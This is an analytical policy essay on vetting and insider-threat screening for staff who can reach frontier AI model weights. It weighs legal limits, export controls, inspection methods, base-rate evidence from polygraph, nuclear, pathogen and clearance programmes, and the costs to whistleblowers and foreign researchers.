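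Fox reports that Banks has since described a bipartisan provision in the defence act that would make AI contractors report potential insider threats. Congressional leaders had not published the final text by December 4, so the provision's survival could not yet be confirmed. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had approved three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment and that the package could appear within days. The year before, Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove another of Banks's measures from the act. GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that a draft of that year's act also contained security requirements for AI purchases that addressed insider threats.

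The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would place its duties on the NSA, which would have to produce an AI security playbook. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have to recommend ways to reduce insider threats through personnel vetting, access controls and counterintelligence measures. The playbook would also cover protecting model weights, according to FedScoop. The NSA would send two reports to the intelligence committees, each with a public version (ExecutiveGov, *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*). A House intelligence bill also has a section titled "AI security playbook" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

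This bill covers systems based on what they can do, such as matching human experts in cyber operations or in work on chemical and biological weapons. Those capabilities are a better guide to the harm from theft than the size of a Pentagon contract, but companies could still ignore the playbook.

The government could collect much of the same information without a new law. In October, Banks asked the Pentagon to find out which assets the leading developers consider most sensitive, what counterintelligence measures they have and how they control employees' access, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He cited Linwei Ding's January conviction for economic espionage as an example of the danger, although the judge had already thrown out that conviction.

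### What the law lets a company ask

Any company that screens staff must follow employment and privacy law. SIFMA's *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2025), written for financial firms, has about 24 pages on legal risks and four on measuring whether a programme works.

Questions about foreign ties are the most delicate. The US Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and, in many cases, permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin. A company can ask about relatives and business interests abroad if it asks every applicant for a job with access to the weights, but it cannot ask only those who were born in China, or reject a naturalised American because she grew up in Iran.

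The citizenship rule has an exception for when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the employer to distinguish by citizenship. A duty to report vetting doesn't qualify, because it doesn't require any particular kind of vetting. Under S. 5601, a contractor could therefore be under pressure to show the Pentagon strict screening every 90 days, yet remain fully liable if that screening unlawfully excluded people. A duty to screen could specify which checks companies must make and protect those that made them.

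The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to tell an applicant in writing and get her permission before buying a background report on her. If the employer intends to reject her because of the report, it must first give her a copy. This protects an applicant whose record the reporting agency has confused with someone else's, but it also shows a spy what the company has found.

California, where most frontier developers are based, has its own Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that an employer using an outside investigator must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and let the applicant request a copy of the report. The article cites Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies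 from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments of themselves.

His objection is strong when the report draws on secret sources, but much weaker for an ordinary report compiled from court records and interviews, where a hidden mistake could end someone's career. Just Security proposes two solutions. The government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, or Congress could override California's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The second is easier to limit if Congress defines the jobs narrowly.

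The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets a private employer process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it, with safeguards. An applicant's consent carries little legal weight, because someone who wants the job can hardly refuse. The regulation gives extra protection to information about political opinions and ethnic origin, so employers take a legal risk if they ask about ideology.

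Companies that signed the EU Code are expected to run background checks, but because the Code is voluntary, it probably isn't a law that authorises them to collect criminal records. They need a basis in national law, which differs between countries. An engineer in Dublin may therefore go through different checks from one in San Francisco with the same access to model weights, and a foreign intelligence service could choose to approach the one whose employer knows less about them.

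Private companies also lack access to the government's vetting. US security clearances are for people who need classified information for government work, so a company cannot request one for an engineer just because the engineer handles the weights of a valuable commercial model. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure the most advanced models, and it listed help with vetting as one option. According to Just Security, this help would be particularly useful for foreign staff, whose position also depends on export law.

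### Deemed exports and screening by access

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If a company needs a licence to send a chip design to a country, it also needs one to show the design to an engineer from that country who works in its California office.

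Permanent residents and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons under the export rules. This limits the rules' conflict with the ban on citizenship discrimination, because most of the people the ban protects can see the technology without a licence. A company that reserves a job for US citizens "because of export controls" has usually misunderstood both laws.

AI models make the rule harder to apply because they can produce controlled information on request. An employee who tests an unreleased model with questions about chemical weapons may receive an answer that the law treats as controlled technology, even if the model itself is not controlled. Internal versions are especially likely to give such answers because they are often more capable than public versions and have fewer restrictions.

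The government can also control the models directly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security also cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American developers from frontier models, until the industry objected.

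Companies in other industries handle deemed exports with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A chipmaker can log who opens which file, but Just Security says an AI developer should instead log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because the sensitive information may not exist until someone prompts a model for it. Such logs would help investigators, but they would also record much of each researcher's working day, so the company would have to restrict who could read them.

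Just Security argues that the depth of screening should depend on access rather than nationality. The table shows its proposed levels.

| What the employee can do | Proposed screening |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Check of immigration status and government lists |
| Query unreleased models, or run weapons or cyber evaluations | Review of travel, contacts and business ties involving certain countries |
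| Move raw model weights or disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from government clearances, such as financial vulnerability |

One argument against excluding foreign researchers is that American AI depends on them. Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate that Just Security cites. Of those who published at leading conferences in 2024, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. If American companies excluded them, some would probably work for Chinese developers instead. The rules on arms exports are a precedent for screening, since they allow certain transfers to foreign employees if the company screens them for substantive contacts with particular countries.

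But the second and third levels, which review contacts, would fall hardest on many of the people a nationality rule would exclude. A Chinese citizen might phone her parents in China every week, while most of her American colleagues have no regular contact with anyone there. These levels are still preferable to a nationality rule, because the employee can explain her contacts, and the review might also catch an American who secretly advises a foreign company, whom a nationality rule would miss.

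Even if a company screens staff by their access, export law still treats them differently by nationality. Just Security notes that some licence exceptions cover citizens of partner countries but no comparable one covers Chinese citizens. Each licence application covers one person, who can't do the controlled work while waiting. For technology under the arms-export rules, US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so a company might have to keep them out of certain weapons evaluations. With a good control plan, this restriction would affect a few jobs rather than everyone who uses the model.

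### Four elements and four ways to organise them

In the RAND report on securing frontier AI, Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cyber security. They found that rules work less well when any of four elements is weak: the capacity of the institution in charge, the security requirements, the verification of compliance, and enforcement.

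Screening requirements would specify which jobs need which checks and how often to repeat them. The government could verify compliance through audits, inspections and incident reports, and enforce the requirements with fines or the loss of a contract. It would need investigators who can judge a vetting file and engineers who can tell from a company's computer systems who has access to the model weights.

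S. 5601 would be strongest on enforcement, because companies would not want to lose a large Pentagon contract. Its main weakness is that it sets no minimum standard for vetting, so a Pentagon official could find that a company had screened nobody and still have no violation to punish. As The Vanguard USA describes the bill, verification would also depend largely on the contractor's own certificates.

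Mitch and colleagues outline four ways to govern the security of AI developers. The ratings in the table are their judgments, not measurements.

| Model | How it works | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department inspects all high-risk developers and can suspend their operations | High | High | High |
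| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government adopt its standards and undergo outside audits | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and can withdraw a company's certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices and may use shared intelligence, advice and vetting | Low | Low | Low |

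Only the first model would cover a dangerous developer that did not want to take part. It would need an act of Congress, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could burden smaller companies and help foreign competitors. Authorisation for federal use could rely on existing purchasing powers, but a company could stop selling to the government if the standards were too demanding. S. 5601 resembles this model but lacks its standards and outside audits.

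In the third model, companies help write rules they will later have to follow. They know which controls are practical, and they may take their own rules more seriously than a regulator's. But they also have an incentive to write rules they can already meet. The fourth model costs companies least, but a company that neglects vetting is unlikely to volunteer for more of it.

Mitch and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous advanced AI is and how far the market already rewards good security. A government standard for screening, though, could impose quite a small burden if it covered only people with the highest level of access. Even if a thorough investigation cost $10,000, a developer could vet 50 people for $500,000, which is what Anthropic spent on compute every 15 minutes in the first half of 2026. Delays and lost recruits would probably cost more than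 the investigations. A government scheme could also check intelligence records, which an industry consortium cannot do alone.

### What an inspector could check

The most useful document for an inspector is probably the list of accounts that can read, copy or change the model weights. The inspector should take it directly from the storage system, because a list prepared by the security team may leave out accounts the team has forgotten. The inspector can then quickly check every account against the list of people who have passed screening.

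A comparison might show 60 accounts but 52 approved people. Of the other eight accounts, five might belong to automated programs, two to contractors and one to an engineer who has left. The company would have to say who controls each program, since anyone who can change its code may be able to use its access. The inspector should also look for people who are not on the list but could add themselves to it.

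The next step is to read a random sample of the vetting files. The inspector could call the universities and former employers again, and check that the company completed each investigation before it granted access. The dates matter because a company expecting an inspection could screen everyone the month before. Under a 90-day reporting rule, an unscreened person given access the day after one certificate could also use that access for almost three months before the next.

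Screening files contain details of employees' debts and families, and sometimes criminal records, so an inspector should not copy them all. For most employees, the inspector would need to see only the dates, the checks made and the decision. The inspector could read a small number of files in full, on the company's premises, to judge whether the decisions were reasonable. A law would have to allow this explicitly, because privacy rules may otherwise prevent the company from showing the files to the inspector.

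The time a company takes to remove access is easy to measure, because the personnel system records when someone leaves or changes jobs and the access system records when the account loses its permissions. But the median can mislead. If a company removes access within an hour for 199 of 200 departing staff but forgets the last person for three months, the median is still an hour or less, even though a thief could use the forgotten account during that time. The inspector should ask for the longest delays and review how those accounts were used in the meantime.

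Records alone can't show whether the controls would stop anyone, so the inspector should also stage tests. With the agreement of a few senior managers, an employee could try to copy a dummy file as large as a set of weights, or ask a colleague, without giving a reason, to approve access. Someone posing as a recruiter could offer staff money for advice, and the inspector could count how many report the approach. Mitch and colleagues' first model includes independent government penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system.

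Passing a few tests does not show that a monitoring system is reliable. A system that misses one theft in four would still catch all ten of ten staged thefts about 6 percent of the time. The tests also need to vary, because a company may learn to recognise the inspector's dummy file and still fail to detect anything else.

Incident reports are the hardest evidence to interpret. A company may report no suspected thefts only because it never checks its logs. Better monitoring usually produces more reports at first, so a regulator that treats a high number as a failure would discourage companies from looking for thefts. The regulator would do better to compare the reports with other records, such as dismissals, lawsuits against former employees and the security team's case notes. Protected interviews with staff could reveal incidents that managers decided not to record.

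A complete vetting file proves that the company asked certain questions, received answers and made a decision, but not that the answers were true. Ruth, the applicant with the gambling debts, would have a complete file that didn't mention her private loan, and the file would go out of date as soon as her circumstances changed.

A complete set of screening files doesn't prove that only the people screened can reach the model weights. Fifty well-vetted engineers may share a password with an unvetted contractor, so the inspector also needs the access list. If one of the engineers is planning a theft, his file will probably look much like the others.

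## Evidence on whether personnel screening works

Malicious insiders are so rare that even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a frontier developer has 5,000 staff with access to sensitive systems, and five of them intend to steal or sabotage something. Suppose also that its check catches 80 percent of malicious staff and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The check would flag four of the five and about 250 innocent people, so fewer than 2 percent of those flagged would be real threats.

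Catching all five malicious employees would raise the share of flagged staff who are real threats only from 1.6 to 2 percent. If the check still caught four but wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent staff instead of 5 percent, the share would rise to about 7 percent. The share is low mainly because of the base rate, the proportion of staff who are malicious. If 50 of the 5,000 were malicious, the original check would catch 40 of them, and 14 percent of the people it flagged would be real threats.

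An employee who passes the check has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of being malicious, down from 1 in 1,000 before screening. But one malicious employee has also passed, and a company that relaxed its other precautions because everyone had passed could end up less safe than before.

### What the polygraph calculation found

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, at first tested an estimated 800 employees. Congress extended the programme to 13,000 people in 1999 and to about 20,000 the next year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Congress asked for a scientific review in 2001, after both expansions, partly because some laboratory staff objected.

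That review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that the test would rate a random liar as more suspicious than a random truthful person 90 percent of the time. The examiner can choose how suspicious a result must look to count as a failure.

| Setting | Spies caught, out of 10 | Loyal staff who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
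|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 5% |

Neither setting is attractive, and real results would probably be worse, because the council thought polygraph screening could not reach 0.90 in practice. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Screening staff requires broader questions than investigating an incident does. An honest employee can say whether they took a file home yesterday, but may not be sure whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person.

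A test can be useful in an investigation but nearly useless for screening. The National Research Council considered a test that catches half of all liars. If half the people tested were guilty, someone who failed would have an 81 percent chance of being guilty. If one in 1,000 were guilty, the chance would be 0.4 percent. An AI company would therefore learn more from testing the few people who had access to a stolen file than from testing its whole staff every year.

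The arithmetic applies to any check of similar accuracy, including background checks. The 80 and 5 percent in the AI example are invented. They describe a better check than the council's hypothetical polygraph, which flags 16 percent of loyal staff when it catches 80 percent of spies. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for the checks that AI companies use.

Agencies that want to avoid accusing loyal staff tend to choose a lenient threshold for the polygraph. The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs, of which 290 (3 percent) produced significant responses or substantive information. The council inferred that most serious threats would have passed. Yet it found that many security officials believed passing the test cleared a person of suspicion. It calculated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three such tests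 in 15 years without trying to beat them.

### How layered checks change the result

A company can reduce false alarms by running a second check on the people the first one flags. The table shows the results if each check catches 80 percent of malicious staff and flags 5 percent of innocent staff, and if their errors are independent.

| Procedure | Malicious staff found, out of 5 | Innocent staff flagged | Share of flagged staff who are malicious |
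|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Two checks, and both must flag | 3.2 | 12 | 20% |
| Three checks, and all must flag | 2.6 | Fewer than 1 | 80% |
| Two checks, and either may flag | 4.8 | 487 | 1% |

Revoking access only when every check flags an employee protects innocent staff but lets more malicious staff through. After three checks, almost half of the malicious employees have passed at least one and kept their access. Revoking access after any single flag catches more malicious staff but also removes more innocent ones.

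The improvement also depends on the checks making different mistakes. A credit report and a search of court records might both wrongly flag an engineer whose divorce left her in debt, so the second check would not correct the first. A review of what she has copied from the company's systems would give more independent information. Doctors use the same approach when they follow a cheap scan with a biopsy, but the biopsy is much more accurate than the scan. The National Research Council found no comparably accurate second test for disloyalty, no scientific study of which order of checks works best, and no agency with a written standard for combining polygraph results with other evidence.

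At the Department of Energy, further investigation almost always cleared people who had failed the polygraph, unless they confessed. This is to be expected, because spies are so rare that nearly everyone who failed would have been innocent. But the clearances don't show that the investigations could recognise a spy, since investigations that couldn't would also have cleared almost everyone.

### Nuclear power plants

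American nuclear plants have some of the most extensive mandatory checks on private-sector workers. Before someone can enter a plant's protected area without an escort, the plant must complete an FBI criminal history review, a psychological assessment, drug and alcohol tests, and reviews of work, education and credit history, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*. Random drug and alcohol testing continues afterwards. A plant may rely on a contractor's checks, but only the company licensed to run the plant can grant access under federal regulations (eCFR).

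The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects these programmes. Its *Access Authorization* (2024) tells inspectors to verify that a plant is carrying out its approved programme and that the programme provides assurance that staff are trustworthy and reliable. These inspections check procedures. There seems to be no readily available national count of how many people the plants refuse, and no estimate of how many acts of sabotage the refusals prevented.

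In 2010, Yemen arrested Sharif Mobley, an American who had worked as a labourer at several nuclear plants, as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. The NRC Office of the Inspector General then audited how well the commission oversaw access to plants. The office recommended improving, among other things, training in behavioural observation, which teaches staff to notice and report worrying changes in their colleagues. This was sensible because Mobley's views could have changed after his background check. But the audit assessed oversight of the access programmes, and a well-supervised programme can still be bad at identifying dangerous people.

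Drug testing is the exception, because it produces results that regulators can measure. PNNL, a government laboratory, used plants' reports from 2016 to 2019 to develop measures such as the rate of violations in tests before access and in random tests afterwards. Random tests show roughly how many staff break the rule, including those nobody suspects. In June 2026, the NRC proposed cutting the random testing rate for some plant employees from 50 to 25 percent a year, because long-term data showed fewer positive results and fewer attempts to cheat in those groups, according to the law firm Pillsbury. No laboratory test can detect an intention to steal, so a regulator of AI companies could not use similar data to adjust vetting.

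Under the NRC's system, plants also check laboratories by sending them samples whose contents the plants already know. An AI company could similarly test its background investigators with fictitious applicants who have a false degree or a hidden foreign employer. This would measure how often the investigators catch the kinds of deception the company thought of, but a foreign intelligence service might use methods that are harder to detect.

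### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

In the United States, anyone who wants access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, must pass an FBI security risk assessment. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. The programme granted 4,210 new and renewed approvals during the year and refused 18 people, or about one for every 230 approvals. From 2015 to 2023, it refused between 10 and 30 people a year.

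The assessment is an electronic search for facts that legally disqualify someone, and a laboratory must have it repeated every three years. In 2024, seven of the 18 refusals were for being in the country unlawfully, six for serious criminal convictions and three for unlawful drug use. One person was under indictment, and a court or other authority had judged another mentally unfit. Four people appealed, and all four lost. None of these categories directly measures intent to misuse a pathogen, and a foreign agent with a clean record and a valid visa could pass.

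The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illnesses or deaths among the public. This record measures outcomes rather than completed checks, but it is weak evidence for screening because the laboratories also have locks, inventories, inspections and protective equipment. Deliberate attacks are also so rare that a period without one is little evidence that screening prevented any. If, without screening, insiders would carry out one attack every 50 years on average, there would still be about a two in three chance of seeing none in 21 years.

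The programme's security reports are no easier to interpret. In 2024 the programme reported 14 matters to the FBI. Nine concerned lost material. The laboratory recovered one item, and the other eight losses resulted from record-keeping problems. Another matter concerned a former employee associated with a loss. The programme can use these reports to find weak inventories, but they can't show how many thefts would have occurred if the FBI had approved the 18 people it rejected.

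### Security clearances

About four million Americans are eligible for access to classified information. The government used to reinvestigate them every five or ten years but has moved to continuous vetting, with automated searches of criminal, financial, travel and other records. The Defense Department said in October 2021 that it had enrolled its entire cleared workforce, more than three million people.

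Officials can now learn of an arrest within days instead of years, but faster alerts do not necessarily mean fewer leaks. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the intelligence director's office had no plan for measuring how well continuous evaluation worked. The following year it added the clearance process to its list of high-risk programmes, partly because the government lacked measures of the quality of its investigations.

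Counts of completed investigations can greatly overstate how many were done properly. USIS, a contractor that carried out background investigations for the government, had to review each file before submitting it. The Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2012 USIS submitted at least 665,000 files without the proper review, about 40 percent of its total. The company settled the case in 2015 with no finding of liability. If the allegation was right, official statistics counted hundreds of thousands of people as fully investigated even though their files had not been properly reviewed.

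The government has little evidence from any of the three schemes that screening itself reduced incidents. When Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes for RAND, they relied on measures of adoption, judging regimes less effective when organisations failed to comply or left gaps in their security. Thefts are hard to measure because they are rare and often secret, but full compliance with a regime doesn't show that its checks work.

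### Vetted insiders who did harm

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), had a top secret clearance when he copied a vast number of classified documents and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. USIS had handled his most recent reinvestigation in 2011, and officials later criticised it as incomplete. He might have passed even a thorough investigation. He said he acted because he objected to government surveillance, and credit reports and court records don't show political convictions that someone keeps private. Tighter limits on what one administrator could copy would probably have helped more than a better investigation, because his job as a system administrator gave him unusually wide access.

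Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, obtained his top secret clearance in 2021 and began sharing classified information with an online chat group the following year. Automated searches of public records would have missed messages in a private group, but the Air Force inspector general found that supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job and told him to stop. Some colleagues knew more and deliberately didn't report all of it. He continued until his arrest in April 2023, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

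Prosecutors said that Teixeira's high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns and petrol bombs, and that police had refused him a firearms permit because of it. Many teenagers say alarming things and never leak a secret, so a rule excluding all of them would have the same false-alarm problem as the polygraph, even though the facts about Teixeira look decisive now.

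The case of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory, is more doubtful. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department formally concluded in 2010 that he had acted alone, but a National Academies panel said in 2011 that the science by itself could not establish definitively where the anthrax in the letters came from. Some of his colleagues have never accepted that he was guilty.

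A separate panel of psychiatrists and other experts examined Ivins's medical records and concluded that his history of mental illness should have prevented him from getting a clearance, and that the Army could have obtained the records because he had signed a waiver. If Ivins was guilty, the Army overlooked relevant information it had the right to read. But most people with a history of mental illness never harm anyone, and scientists who expect to lose their jobs over psychiatric treatment have a reason to avoid it. The case also predates the FBI assessments, which began in 2003. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents must now assess their staff's suitability in addition to relying on the FBI's search.

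Snowden, Teixeira and Ivins all held positions of trust after official checks, but an AI company would need different safeguards against each case. Narrower access might have limited what Snowden could take. Teixeira's colleagues needed to report what they saw, and if Ivins was guilty, the Army needed to read his file.

### Why successful screening leaves no trace

Cases like these make screening look worse than it is, because newspapers can report only the insiders it missed. Suppose 20 people would steal from a company if it had no screening. Eight never apply because they know about the checks. The company rejects six more for reasons such as false job histories, without learning what they had planned. The remaining six pass and steal. Screening has prevented 14 of the 20 thefts, but the only thefts on record are the six by people who passed.

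However, a useless scheme could produce the same record. If only six people had wanted to steal, and all six passed, there would still be six thefts by vetted staff. A company can count the applicants it rejected, but it can't tell how many of them would have done harm. Perhaps some of the 18 people who failed the pathogen assessment in 2024 were dangerous, or perhaps none were.

Deterrence is especially hard to measure. The National Research Council thought it likely that polygraphs deter some people and draw admissions from others because people believe the machine works, but it found very little scientific evidence about what produces deterrence. A lenient test might deter people who don't know it is lenient, but the effect would weaken if everyone learned that nobody fails. A government that published reliable failure statistics could help the public judge a weak test but also make the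 test less useful.

Better evidence would need a comparison group. A regulator could introduce stricter checks at some companies a year before others and compare thefts, but there are so few frontier developers and known thefts that the result would mostly reflect chance. The regulator could learn more from frequent events, such as unauthorised attempts to open restricted files. If those attempts fell after vetting became stricter, that would be indirect evidence that the vetting worked, provided the company didn't change its access rules at the same time.

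### The costs of delay and false exclusion

Screening causes delays even when it finds nothing. In November 2003, when the pathogen scheme was new, the FBI had 3,855 applications waiting. It cut that number to 401 by June 2004 and then routinely finished assessments in 45 days or less. Investigations for top secret clearances often take many months. If a researcher on $1 million a year could do no useful work for 45 days, her employer would lose about $123,000 in pay, far more than the likely price of the investigation. Giving her work that doesn't need sensitive access would avoid much of that loss.

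Staff can remain under false suspicion long after the checks end. At one point the Central Intelligence Agency had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. Some officers were in effect suspended for years, and a commission on FBI security described the effect on morale as "devastating". Another commission warned of severe morale problems at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The National Research Council, which discusses both commissions, considered the loss of valuable staff harmful to security in itself, because the laboratories needed them to do the work that screening was meant to protect.

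Rejecting an innocent person does more harm when that person is hard to replace. The council contrasts a nuclear physicist with an airport baggage screener. A leading AI researcher is more like the physicist, and if she works on safety, excluding her could raise the risk of an accident while lowering the risk of theft. Wrongly rejecting an applicant usually does less harm than wrongly excluding an existing employee, who already has specialised skills and knows the company's systems.

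Screening may cast false suspicion on some groups more than others. The council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show polygraph responses resembling those of liars. Background investigators could also misjudge such people. For example, an engineer who knows that her employer distrusts people from her country may seem nervous in an interview about foreign contacts, even though she has nothing to hide.

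### Whistleblowers

A company that can withdraw an employee's access for security reasons can also use that power against a critic. In 1988, the US Supreme Court limited outside review of government security clearance decisions because it considered them a matter for the executive branch. A 2012 presidential directive forbids officials to use clearances to punish whistleblowers, but an employee still has to show that the stated security concern was a pretext. An AI researcher who lost access to internal models could be unable to do her job even if the company never dismissed her.

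Continuous evaluation also risks mistaking whistleblowers for thieves. Software that looks for unusual behaviour might flag an engineer who collects documents about a dangerous model before going to a regulator, since a thief would collect documents too. Whistleblowing and theft can also overlap, as Snowden's case shows. He broke the law and exposed secrets well beyond domestic surveillance, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of phone records he revealed went further than Congress had authorised.

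It is unclear how many employees stay silent about problems because of screening, since a decision not to report leaves no record. Their silence could also weaken enforcement of a minimum share of spending on safety, which would rely partly on employees' reports. A law could reduce the conflict between screening and reporting by giving staff a protected route to a regulator, barring companies from treating use of it as a security concern, and letting an outsider review any loss of access that follows a complaint.

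### Losing foreign researchers

According to the 2023 estimate above, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Just Security notes that no figures for individual companies are public, although Anthropic, OpenAI and others have recruited heavily from this group. It also cites an estimate that 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. China is trying to recruit researchers, including people with no previous ties to the country, through programmes such as Qiming.

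The Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft, gives some idea of how scientists respond to suspicion. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or positions rather than spying, and several collapsed. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, acknowledging that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

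Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around the time the China Initiative ended. About six in ten had considered leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had won federal grants said they now avoided applying for them. The researchers also tracked moves using the addresses on scientific papers and estimated that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 percent after the initiative began.

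The initiative did not cause all of that increase. The pandemic, stricter visa rules and better-funded Chinese universities also gave scientists reasons to leave, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer the survey. Criminal prosecution is also much more threatening than a questionnaire about foreign contacts. But even if screening drove away only a small share of foreign researchers, an AI company could lose far more researchers than it has thieves. If 700 of its 1,000 researchers came from abroad and 5 percent of those 700 left, it would lose 35 people, while at a rate of one malicious employee in 1,000 its whole research staff would include only one thief.

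Screening can still be worthwhile despite that comparison, because one thief with the weights of a dangerous model could do enormous harm. But the comparison does make it important how a company screens. Just Security warns that any developer's future models could face controls like those of June 2026, which cut off access to two models for all of Anthropic's foreign employees, regardless of their records.

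### Confining the checks to a few posts

The usual reply to these objections is that thorough vetting should apply only to people who could do the most damage. If 50 of the 5,000 employees in the first example can copy the model weights, thoroughly vetting only those 50 would wrongly flag two or three people instead of 250. The company could investigate each flagged person carefully, and the other 4,950 employees would need only basic checks.

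Testing fewer people doesn't make each test more accurate, however. The commission on FBI security said that testing only staff in the riskiest posts would minimise false positives. The National Research Council corrected this: it would reduce their total number, but any innocent person who took the test would be as likely to fail as before. If the rate of malicious staff among the 50 were one in 1,000, fewer than 2 percent of those flagged would still be real threats, but the company would have few enough cases to handle them fairly. Testing only the 50 would also leave thousands of people with little vetting, so the reply works only if those people can't reach the weights.

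Tiered screening may also burden more employees than the word "tier" suggests. Just Security's middle tier covers anyone who queries unreleased models, which could include most of the technical staff at a frontier developer. If that were 2,000 people, a review of foreign contacts that wrongly flagged 5 percent would put about 100 innocent employees under suspicion, many of them probably foreign-born. A company could shrink the middle tier by giving most staff versions of unreleased models that refuse questions about weapons and reserving the unrestricted versions for the teams that test them.

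In a very small group, people may be able to guess when they will be randomly rechecked, for example if a company rechecks a few of its ten weight administrators each year. The NRC has the same problem with drug tests at small sites. According to Pillsbury, the agency's June 2026 proposal would require plants with small testing groups to join a shared pool run by an outside administrator. Frontier developers could likewise let an outside body choose whom to recheck and when, which would also stop managers from sparing their friends or singling out their critics.
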